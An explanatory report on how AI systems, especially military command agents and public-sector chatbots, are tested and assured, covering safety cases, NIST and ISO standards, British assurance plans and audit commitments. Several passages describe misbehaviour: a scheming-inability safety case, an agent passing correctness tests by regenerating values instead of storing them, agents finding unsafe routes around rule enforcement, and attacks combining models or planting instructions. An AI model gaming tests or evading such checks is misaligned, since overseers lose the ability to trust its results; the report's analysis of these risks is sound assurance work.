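Suppose the enemy starts to send lorries in tight convoys, and the program draws one box around every three, so it reports only a third of them. The testers' count of 960 is still correct. The argument failed because it depended on the unstated assumption that lorries on the road would be as easy to tell apart as those in the test. Testing the program on another 10,000 photographs of single lorries would not have exposed the mistake.

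Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim. It recommends that teams record the assumptions behind each defeater, and their reason if they dismiss it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when conditions change. Here, the army could test the program on convoys or limit the claim to lorries that travel alone.

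Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because doing so would require exceptional stealth. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers responded by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage was an accident rather than a plot, but it shows that a very harmful change can get through ordinary checks without stealth. DeepMind's stealth tests could therefore be entirely accurate and still not support its conclusion.

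### Eight assumptions about the system under test

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing tests can support this kind of argument for AI agents that help commanders direct their forces, such as those the Pentagon announced in June 2026. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

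The first group of assumptions concerns whether testers can specify the system in advance. Testers assume that they can divide its behaviour into classes and test a sample of each, and that they know what inputs it will receive and which tools and databases it will use. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent recommends how to allocate units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack starts, moving the unit that screens it. A tester might class both as "unit reassignments" and try only the first. The agent works out its proposals as events unfold, so testers cannot list them all beforehand and pick out the dangerous ones. It also chooses which reporting systems to consult, so testers do not fully control its inputs.

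Testers also assume that repeated trials sample the same process, that results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. The study describes an agent that maintains a picture of the surrounding forces for a group of warships and passes it on at each change of watch. The agent doesn't separate its own inferences from what the sensors observed, so an incoming officer might mistake last night's guess that a contact is a fishing boat for a confirmed sighting. The agent's memory also affects what it does next, so it is no longer quite the system that passed the test, but its version number is the same and current practice does not call for a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system but remove much of the agent's benefit.

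The third group contains a single assumption, that testers can understand a system from its parts. In another scenario, a planning agent assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans may assume different timetables or put the same forces in different places. Testing the subagents separately cannot reveal these conflicts. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two models that each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of attacks. An attacker who used them together got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The experiment supports the principle, but it involved a deliberate attack and no command system, so it does not show how often military agents would fail this way.

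The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. The allocation agent produces new proposals whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer who approves them has the least time to check each one when the fighting is heaviest. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped checking them, so the study recommends recording when officers reject a proposal and why.

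### Claims that tests might still support

Richard and colleagues think that documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims, which tests could support if the methods mature:

| Claim | Possible method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dependable in one defined role and setting | Sample test scenarios from a declared range of conditions, as the self-driving car industry does | An enemy can create conditions outside the range |
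| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the result looks acceptable | Check each step, including the choice and order of tools | Labelling steps is expensive, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Block any action that breaks a rule | Commanders' goals are hard to turn into precise rules |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Run the same task many times to establish a baseline | A good average can hide instability on particular tasks |
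| Testers can trace a change and judge whether it was justified | Keep logs, replay runs and alter items in memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach every decision that depends on them | Track which conclusions rest on which records | Harm may occur before all copies are corrected |
| Testers can measure how the assembled system differs from its parts | Vary how the agents are organised, and attack the whole system | Tests cover only the scenarios tried |
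| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effect | Standard ways for agents to hand over work are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source and see how it spreads | Plant known faults | Checks between agents miss errors that look plausible |
| Testers can detect new behaviour that emerges from the group | Monitor the agents' stability over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

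The third claim is that the agent cannot move a screening unit without approval. Software could enforce this by blocking any such order unless a named officer had approved it. This claim is much narrower than "the agent allocates forces well", but testers have a realistic chance of establishing it.

The second claim is harder to support because somebody has to judge long records of an agent's work. Language models can do this cheaply, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They would use such judges to explore and sort results but not to certify a system.

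### Evidence that expires

Some of the evidence for these claims can come only from real use. Richard and colleagues therefore want armed forces to treat deployment as a decision they keep reviewing. Approval would last only while stated conditions held, and a named person or body would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the warships' agent, approval might lapse after three months, or sooner if the agent gained access to a new sensor or its behaviour came to differ too much from what testers had seen.

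One way to measure that movement is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, and give both versions a sample of the same live inputs. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy normally agree on 90 per cent of inputs. If the agent in service agrees with the copy on only 42 out of 50, a result at least that low would occur about one time in eight even if the agent had not changed. If it agrees at the same rate over a larger sample, on 420 out of 500, it has almost certainly changed. But the change may be an improvement, since the agent in service has learned things about the local situation that the copy has not. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much change, or what kind, should trigger a new test.

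A fixed expiry date is a crude safeguard, because an agent can change in a day or stay much the same for a year. It is still useful because it forces a review even if monitoring has missed something. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence be recorded with the exact configuration it applies to, its expiry date and its dependencies. If the army fitted a new camera to its drone, for example, the photograph tests would lapse but a test of the radio link might not. This could avoid a lot of repeated testing if the record of dependencies is complete. Srivastava has not tested the proposal on a real system.

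The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also wanted to know how long it would remain valid. The case depended on the absence of certain abilities, and DeepMind was working to improve some of them, so its own progress could make the case out of date.

### Weaknesses of the study

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of tests and agents, and did not test an agent themselves. The documents they used were public, so classified programmes may already have better methods, and formal guidance often leaves out what experienced testers do. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, but chose them through personal contacts. The study therefore shows that the public record does not justify broad confidence in military agents, though armed forces may still be able to test them.

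The size of the problem also depends on the agent. An army could choose one with no memory between sessions, a fixed list of tools and no subagents. That would restore several of the assumptions but make the agent less useful. Its behaviour would still not be repeatable, as the Princeton tests of agents showed.

The most important omission is supervision. Richard and colleagues identify the assumption but do not assess whether tests can support it, because that would take experiments with people. They add that testers must measure how an agent performs before anyone can judge whether an officer relies on it appropriately. These are good reasons, but the omission matters because the officer who approves a proposal is often the last safeguard against a bad one. An army could establish all ten claims and still not know whether the officer would notice that the agent was about to move the screening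 unit.

### Proof and simulation

Supporters of formal methods would rely less on samples and more on mathematical proof. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a proof can establish only that a program meets its written requirements under stated assumptions about the world. The requirements may not match what people want, and the assumptions may be wrong. In one of their examples, an AI agent asked to speed up a data storage system made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it regenerated the test values on request instead of storing them, which worked only because the values were predictable. Nobody had thought to write down that a storage system must store whatever users put in it, so proving that the program met its written requirements would not have caught the problem.

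Writing the requirements in mathematical form is difficult too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. A proof based on a wrong translation could be valid without showing that the system meets the intended requirement.

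In one study of customer service agents, software that enforced rules while the agents worked blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for seven of their nine main findings at the lowest level of certainty, so these figures may not apply to newer models or other work. They still show why an army that blocks dangerous actions should also measure how much useful work the agent gets done.

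A programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. By November 2025 ARIA had shifted the programme towards more general tools for mathematical assurance, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025). In May 2026 it updated the programme's thesis to focus on those tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the shift to rapid progress in AI, so the change is not evidence that the original aim was impossible.

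Simulation can supply many more trials, but an assurance case that relies on it must also argue that the simulated battles are close enough to real ones. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland, suggests using simulation more modestly, to find the conditions where accidents are most likely. It also recommends field exercises to bring testing closer to real use.

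### Staged release and operational experience

Armed forces could also license a system for easy tasks first and extend the licence as evidence accumulates. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, compare this to a driving licence, which lets someone drive certain vehicles without proving that they will never crash. A reconnaissance drone that plans its own route might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or areas with obstacles, but not both together, and finally for general use. Its record at each stage would count as evidence for the next. If the drone kept learning, it would need periodic recertification, and there might never be an "end of test phase".

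This approach produces evidence from real use while limiting the harm from early mistakes, but the army still has to justify each step. If the drone made 300 flights in light winds without a collision, its collision rate in those conditions would probably be below 1 per cent. Those flights would provide little evidence of how it would perform in gusts between tall buildings, and none of how it would perform if an enemy jammed its navigation. Staged release is therefore most convincing when each stage adds one difficulty and the army can stop before much damage is done.

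Krentsel and colleagues regard acceptable behaviour in real use as the ultimate test, and earlier tests as substitutes for it. They are right that only real use includes every condition that matters, but a long record without a disaster can mislead. On 2 September 2006, the RAF patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the official review found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", after 30 years of successful flying, had fatally undermined the work.

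Those 30 years did include warnings. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm. The RAF also began to use the ageing aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s, so its earlier record became weaker evidence. Operational experience is good evidence only if people record near misses, investigate them and check that conditions have stayed the same.

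Haddon-Cave, who led the review, was just as critical of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the manufacturers, and the crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in it. It did not properly address 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety", but he still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to think about risk. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. For the warships' agent, that would mean asking the officers on watch which of its mistakes they had caught, and how close they had come to missing them.

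## How a testing standard is written and agreed

Standards can give the writers and readers of an assurance case shared terms and agreed test methods, which make the case easier to check. An agency can issue guidance such as NIST's TEVV-Athlon by itself, but a standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

### Four kinds of standard

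A standard for lorry-finding programs could do any of four jobs:

| Kind | What it might contain | What meeting it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Whether a half-hidden lorry counts as a lorry | Suppliers mean the same thing by the same words | Whether any of their programs work |
| Test method | How to choose photographs and count misses | Two suppliers' scores are comparable | Whether either score is good enough |
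| Management system | How the supplier assigns responsibility and reviews risks | The supplier runs its AI work in an orderly way | How many lorries this program finds |
| Performance requirement | At least 95 per cent of lorries found in daylight desert | The program reached that level in the test | How it performs in a forest |

Buyers can easily mistake compliance with a management standard for evidence that a product works well. ISO/IEC 42001, probably the best-known AI standard, covers how an organisation sets objectives for its AI, assesses the risks and reviews the results. A supplier could meet it and still sell a program that finds only 60 per cent of lorries, so a buyer who needs 95 per cent has to see test results as well.

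A buyer learns more from a performance requirement, but it is hard to write one for AI because chatbots, for example, do many different jobs. Motorcycle helmets all do much the same job, so one standard can limit the force that reaches the rider's head.

### From proposal to publication

Much of the work on AI takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) represents Britain. A new standard normally goes through six steps:

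1. *Proposal.* A national body suggests a project. The other members vote on it, and enough of them have to promise experts.
2. *Working drafts.* Those experts write the text in a working group.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies send comments, and the group decides what to do about each one.
4. *Enquiry ballot.* National bodies vote on a nearly finished draft and can send more comments.
5. *Final ballot.* If the text has changed in substance, national bodies vote again, this time only to accept or reject it.
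6. *Publication and revision.* ISO and IEC publish the standard. At least every five years, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

The whole route usually takes between 18 months and three years.

Consensus in this system means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a matter of substance, and it does not require unanimity. In the enquiry ballot, at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating countries voted and nine said no, the draft would pass the first test with 70 per cent in favour but fail the second with 30 per cent against.

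These rules stop a narrow majority from imposing a standard, but they can encourage vague wording. If half of the experts want testers to report average performance and the rest want worst-case performance, the quickest compromise may be a clause telling testers to choose suitable measures, which would not help an army compare two suppliers.

### What exists so far

SC 42 has dozens of standards and projects. These are some of the main ones for management and testing, including projects that NIST listed among its contributions in March 2026:

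| ISO/IEC number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 22989 | Concepts and terms | Published in 2022; amendment on generative AI on NIST's list |
| 42001 | AI management systems | Published in 2023; guidance on applying it (42003) on NIST's list |
| 4213 | Performance metrics | 2022 version covers classification; broader version on NIST's list |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods for the robustness of neural networks | Published in 2023 |
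| 42119 series | Testing of AI | Overview published in 2025; two parts on red teaming on NIST's list |
| 25570 | Reliability assessment | On NIST's list |
| 25589 | Framework for human/machine teaming | On NIST's list |

Standards for testing AI have lagged behind those for management and terminology. According to NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards, quoted in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), relatively few SC 42 projects focused on measurement. None covered how to monitor the effects of deployed AI on society. The projects on reliability and red teaming suggest that the measurement gap is beginning to close.

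NIST has also ranked topics by how ready they are for standardisation. It considers terminology, TEVV methods and security both urgent and ready. Shared test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard) need more scientific work. Explainability and the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making need significant foundational work. The teaming framework may therefore settle some terms, but it is unlikely to contain proven tests of whether an analyst will notice a program's mistakes.

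### NIST's zero drafts

People involved in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that they need standards quickly and that the work needs experts who do not usually take part. These aims are hard to combine because each new participant may raise objections that the others have to resolve. In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it develops with public comments before the formal process begins. A committee can then start from a nearly complete text.

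NIST offered four possible topics and asked which should come first. It chose testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and public documentation of AI models and datasets, after adjusting the scope to limit overlap with existing projects. It set aside the other two, a map of the parts of an AI system and measures against the risks of synthetic content, but may return to them. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments and submits it to a standards body.

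In July 2025, NIST published the TEVV outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification*. It proposes a general framework for choosing tests. The main text would define terms, explain the limits of each activity and describe what an organisation needs, including clear objectives, enough money and independent assessors. One appendix would contain worked examples, and another would list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses.

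Evaluation, the broadest term in the outline, means judging how far a system meets stated criteria, by any documented method. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, so a housing office that interviewed tenants about its chatbot would be evaluating it but not testing it. Agreeing on these meanings would be useful because the British civil service framework uses "evaluation" and "testing" in other senses.

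The proposed advice on reporting could help buyers most. Under it, evaluators would state what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how widely they apply, how they may change over time, and why the evaluators made their main choices. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model. Its findings would miss weaknesses in the infrastructure around the model, and a report that followed the advice should make clear that the infrastructure was not examined.

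NIST will not prescribe specific methods because it thinks the field is changing too fast. A standard that required a particular benchmark could be out of date by the time it was published, and contracts might still require that benchmark for years afterwards. However, NIST's ranking of topics lists TEVV methods among those that are ready. This may be because readiness varies between methods. NIST describes methods for supervised machine learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, as relatively mature, and the lorry program uses this kind of learning. Methods for agents are much less settled. A framework broad enough to cover both avoids the problem, but it will not make suppliers' scores comparable.

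NIST will also give up control of the text. It plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, which will decide whether to propose it to SC 42, which must then agree to take it on. NIST then expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body, and it does not plan to maintain the document. This follows from the American approach to standards, in which the private sector leads and government agencies are one set of stakeholders among many. The United States also has only one vote in SC 42. Writing the first version will still give NIST some advantage, because anyone who dislikes a clause will have to persuade others to change it.

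No full TEVV draft seems to have appeared yet. As of 30 July 2026, NIST had a full draft only for documentation, and for TEVV it still had only the outline from a year earlier. It took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). No report of a fuller TEVV draft had come out by early December.

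### What three organisations wanted changed

The comments on the outline show some of the disagreements that a committee will have to settle. TechNet (2025), which lobbies for technology executives, praised NIST for not prescribing methods, but asked for several additions that would make the standard more prescriptive. It wanted red teaming moved from the appendix to the main text and made a core step for high-risk systems. It also wanted a library of mathematically defined metrics and a common scale for the severity of faults, like the one that security specialists use for software vulnerabilities. Organisations would choose metrics from the library to suit their needs, but the definitions would first have to be agreed, and NIST had tried to keep that kind of technical detail out.

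The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight requests, including red teaming in the main text, more on agents and checks on where models come from. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, so the two letters are weaker evidence of wide agreement than two independent opinions would be. Both organizations ask for continuous monitoring after deployment. The outline states that some plans may need continuous evaluation or regular re-evaluation, but TechNet thought it did not explicitly recommend continuous monitoring.

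Hugging Face (2025), the model-sharing platform, also liked the flexible approach but objected to NIST's framing. Hugging Face sees TEVV as one approach among several, alongside benchmarking, safety evaluations and studies of AI in real use. NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to include all of these, so the dispute is partly about terminology. But if the committee accepted Hugging Face's view, the standard would also have to explain how organisations should combine the approaches.

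Hugging Face also asked for more measurement science, including accepted thresholds for the reliability and validity of evaluations. It was particularly worried about test questions leaking into training data or turning up in a web search. It cited an analysis in which about 3 per cent of benchmark questions could be found in public sources, and performance fell by 15 per cent without the leak. That fall probably applies only to the affected questions, because 3 per cent of the questions could not lower the overall score by that much for a model that gets most questions right. A small leak may therefore have little effect on an overall score, though it could still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

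The organisations also differed on who should take part. Hugging Face wanted evaluation teams to include the communities that AI affects, and users to have ways to report problems. TechNet called for cooperation between government, academia and industry, and the Chamber stressed industry's leadership, but neither mentioned affected communities. A tenant who has lost a benefit because of a chatbot's mistake may know of a kind of failure that the other participants have not thought to test.

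### The AI Consortium and standards for agents

Anyone can comment on a zero draft by email, and the comments become public. NIST also works through a more closed group, which it renamed the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. The group began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and grew to more than 280 organisations. Its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, nonprofits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The renamed consortium has six task groups, one of which works on the TEVV zero draft. NIST did not expect activity to resume in earnest until August, which may partly explain why there is no full draft.

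NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* do not allow individuals to join on their own behalf. A member organisation normally has to sign a research agreement that names every person who will contribute, even informally. It may describe its role in public only in words that NIST has approved, including a statement that NIST does not endorse any product, which helps to stop companies from using membership as advertising. In May 2026 NIST had still not published records of the group's meetings, goals or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Outsiders will be able to object to a clause in a published draft, but they may not know which members asked for it.

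The group has since taken on more work on agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the NIST SI Consortium and mentions a Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Members of that task group commented on the practices three US agencies published in October for handling misbehaving agents.

NIST had already launched a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, run by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It is meant to make agents secure and able to work with one another. NIST's related projects include ways to identify an agent and control what it may access. Speed matters because developers sometimes create technical protocols for agents outside formal standards bodies, and a protocol could become common practice before any national body has voted on it.

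NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes the kind of research that has to come before a test standard. NIST built an agent that writes reports from a fixed collection of documents, and added automated "probes" that compare each cited claim with its source. One probe checks whether the source supports the claim. Another checks for lost qualifications, such as "suggests" becoming "proves", and a third checks for conclusions too broad for the evidence. The probes use a language model to assess the claims, and since such models can be misled, NIST would need to measure how often their assessments are wrong before a standard could rely on them.

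### The British route

Britain has moved faster on the security of AI, because the government wrote a code of practice and then took it to a standards body:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The government asks for views on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | It publishes the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* |
| April 2025 | The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223 |
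| December 2025 | ETSI completes the European standard, EN 304 223, and announces it the next month |

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies. ETSI completed both steps within a year of the code's publication. This gave the British government's text a formal status across Europe that a national code would not have had, even though Britain has left the European Union.

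The standard has 13 principles, which run from the design of a system to its disposal. The principle on testing requires developers to have their systems tested as part of a security assessment before release, and the organisations that run those systems to test them before deployment. It does not set a maximum success rate for attacks, so two agents could both have been tested as required even if one followed an attacker's planted instructions in 1 per cent of attempts and the other in 80 per cent. A department that buys an agent should therefore ask for the test results as well as a statement that the supplier meets EN 304 223.

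Britain also tries to help people use and influence standards. The Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory launched the AI Standards Hub in October 2022 with government support. The hub offers training, research, discussion forums and a searchable database of AI standards. It does not write standards or certify products. A charity could use the hub to learn that a draft on testing is open for comment, but the charity would still have to pay someone to read the draft and attend the meetings.

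### Is the process too slow?

Sixteen months after the TEVV outline, the formal process has not begun. If NIST submitted a draft in January 2027 and SC 42 took 18 months, the standard would appear in mid-2028. AI changes much faster than that. Models first beat AISI's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December they had broken into its hardest one. A standard test of hacking ability written in April would probably have been too easy by the end of the year.

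Some advice in a standard, such as to use a representative sample or to report uncertainty, will still be sound when today's models are obsolete. Rushing is also risky, because a poor test can be hard to remove once buyers have written it into contracts. The British code shows that a standard can be ready within a year if a government supplies a nearly finished text, but it consists mostly of principles, which are easier to agree on than test methods and pass marks.

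The slow process therefore suits terms and reporting rules better than tests of the newest models. For those tests, departments will have to rely mainly on guidance, which an agency can revise in months but which receives less scrutiny.

### Do companies write their own rules?

Employers usually pay the experts who write standards, and large companies can best afford to send people to years of meetings. Companies can therefore help decide how their own products are judged, and they have a reason to prefer requirements that cost little to meet.

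Defenders of the system can reply that companies know how their products fail and which tests are practical. Competitors also have a reason to block rules that favour one firm. Countries vote in SC 42 rather than companies, but this safeguard is limited because companies take part in the committees that decide how a country votes, and a multinational may do so in several countries.

In their letters to NIST, TechNet and the Chamber asked for more red teaming and monitoring than the outline contained, which does not fit the simplest version of the charge. But the standard was voluntary, so their members could ignore it. Support for the same requirements in a law would be better evidence that the companies accept the cost.

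Governments also have their own interests. The White House's AI Action Plan calls on officials to use standards bodies to promote American innovation and resist authoritarian influence. Lane warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out of their markets.

It is also unclear how much AI standards achieve. The economist Lane, in a report that NIST published but does not necessarily endorse, found no formal or shared way to measure whether they increase innovation or trust. She proposes tracing how the work that goes into a standard leads to its eventual effects, and comparing organisations that the standard affects with similar ones that it does not. For a chatbot testing standard, researchers could count errors in housing offices before and after some of them adopted it, then compare the change in those offices with the change in the others. This comparison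 could still mislead, because careful offices may be more likely to adopt the standard and would probably have made fewer errors anyway.

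## How a standard is supposed to produce trust

A housing office that wants a chatbot rarely employs anyone who can check a supplier's test results, so it has to rely on checks by others. A standard states the requirements, and an assessor checks whether the supplier or its product meets them. An accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. The office then decides to buy based on the assessor's certificate.

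Britain's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), whose CertCheck tool helps buyers find accredited certifiers. Accreditation matters because anyone can issue a certificate. The office can still go wrong if the standard leaves out what tenants need, if the assessor is careless and UKAS misses it, or if the office thinks the certificate covers something it does not.

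### Who checks, and what they can see

A supplier can declare that it meets a standard, a customer can check for itself, or an independent body can certify the supplier.

| | Who checks | What the checker can see | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The supplier | Everything | The supplier's word, and whatever it chooses to publish |
| Customer check | The buyer, or someone it hires | Whatever the contract allows | The results themselves |
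| Independent certification | A certification body | What the supplier shows it, usually in confidence | Usually just the certificate and its scope |

The supplier can see the most but has the strongest reason to be lenient. A customer can test the chatbot on its own tenants' questions, but then every customer has to pay for similar work. An independent certifier spreads the cost across many buyers, who have to trust a check they did not see. That check can vary a lot in depth. DSIT describes a range from full access to a model's inner workings down to access to the relevant documents, so a buyer should ask how much the assessor saw.

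The less often an assessor passes bad products, the more its certificate should raise a buyer's confidence. Suppose 140 of the 200 chatbots on the market are good enough, so a buyer picking at random has a 70 per cent chance of getting a good one. A careful assessor passes 133 of the good ones and 6 of the 60 bad ones, so about 96 per cent of the chatbots it certifies are good. A lax assessor passes all 140 good ones and 48 bad ones, so only 74 per cent of the chatbots it certifies are good, which is barely better than picking at random. The two certificates may look the same to the buyer, and accreditation is meant to stop the lax assessor from issuing certificates.

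### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a certificate covers the supplier and not the chatbot. The supplier could record the risk of misinforming tenants with irregular incomes, put someone in charge of it, schedule a review and get its certificate while the chatbot went on misinforming those tenants.

The certificate still has some value, because a supplier that logs and reviews complaints is more likely to find the fault. But the office should check which parts of the company the certificate covers, since the supplier may have submitted only one division for certification.

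For evidence about the chatbot itself, the office would need something closer to the British Standards Institution (BSI) service that examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to check that it performs as intended. In 2025, UKAS was still developing accreditation for the bodies that issue management certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, so an early certificate may come from a body that nobody had accredited for the work.

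### Britain's plan for independent checkers

The British government's roadmap of September 2025 concentrates on the assessors. DSIT put the number of companies in the AI assurance market at 524, with an estimated 12,500 employees and a contribution to the economy of about £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. The roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the market seems to depend heavily on what counts as assurance. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of the market.

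DSIT named four obstacles:

- *Quality.* Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- *Skills.* The work can require knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Few people have all of these, and firms mostly train their own auditors.
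- *Access to information.* Companies fear giving away trade secrets, and may not know what an assessor needs to see.
- *Innovation.* Methods have to keep up with AI, but investors have little incentive to fund them and developers and assessors have few places to work on them together.

The UK government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying their procedures, or accrediting their firms, and chose to certify the people. It thought certificates for procedures, such as a method for auditing bias, were premature because experts have not settled on the best methods, and a certificate could wrongly imply that they have. Certifying procedures can also be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey that DSIT cites, and the cost put many firms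 off. Accrediting firms would be hard because their services differ so much and there are few standards to hold them to. DSIT left certificates for AI products out of the plan.

It was reasonable to start with auditors, since a well-trained auditor can adapt as methods change. But a qualification does not show that a particular audit was thorough, and it does not let the auditor make a supplier open its files. The roadmap proposes to map what access assessors need and turn that into guidelines, which the government might later find ways to enforce.

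DSIT gave the early work to a consortium, which was to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year. A scheme to certify or register professionals would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. A separate £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to open in spring 2026. By June 2026 the consortium had a division of labour, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional institute for IT, leads the work on the profession, the National Physical Laboratory and AISI lead on measurement and innovation, and techUK leads a group of industry advisers. The Prime Minister broke up DSIT the following month, so other officials now have to finish the work.

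### The auditors in the White House accord

In the United States, the largest AI companies have promised to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what the auditors should check. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control:

1. Controls within the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
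2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal force, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it also lacks penalties, a supervising agency, detailed technical standards and named auditors.

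The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement to hire an auditor by signing a contract.

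Unlike ISO's published standards, these internal standards could also vary by company, so six auditors could all report that their clients met the standard and mean six different things. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

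### The Illinois audits

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires some companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The rule applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

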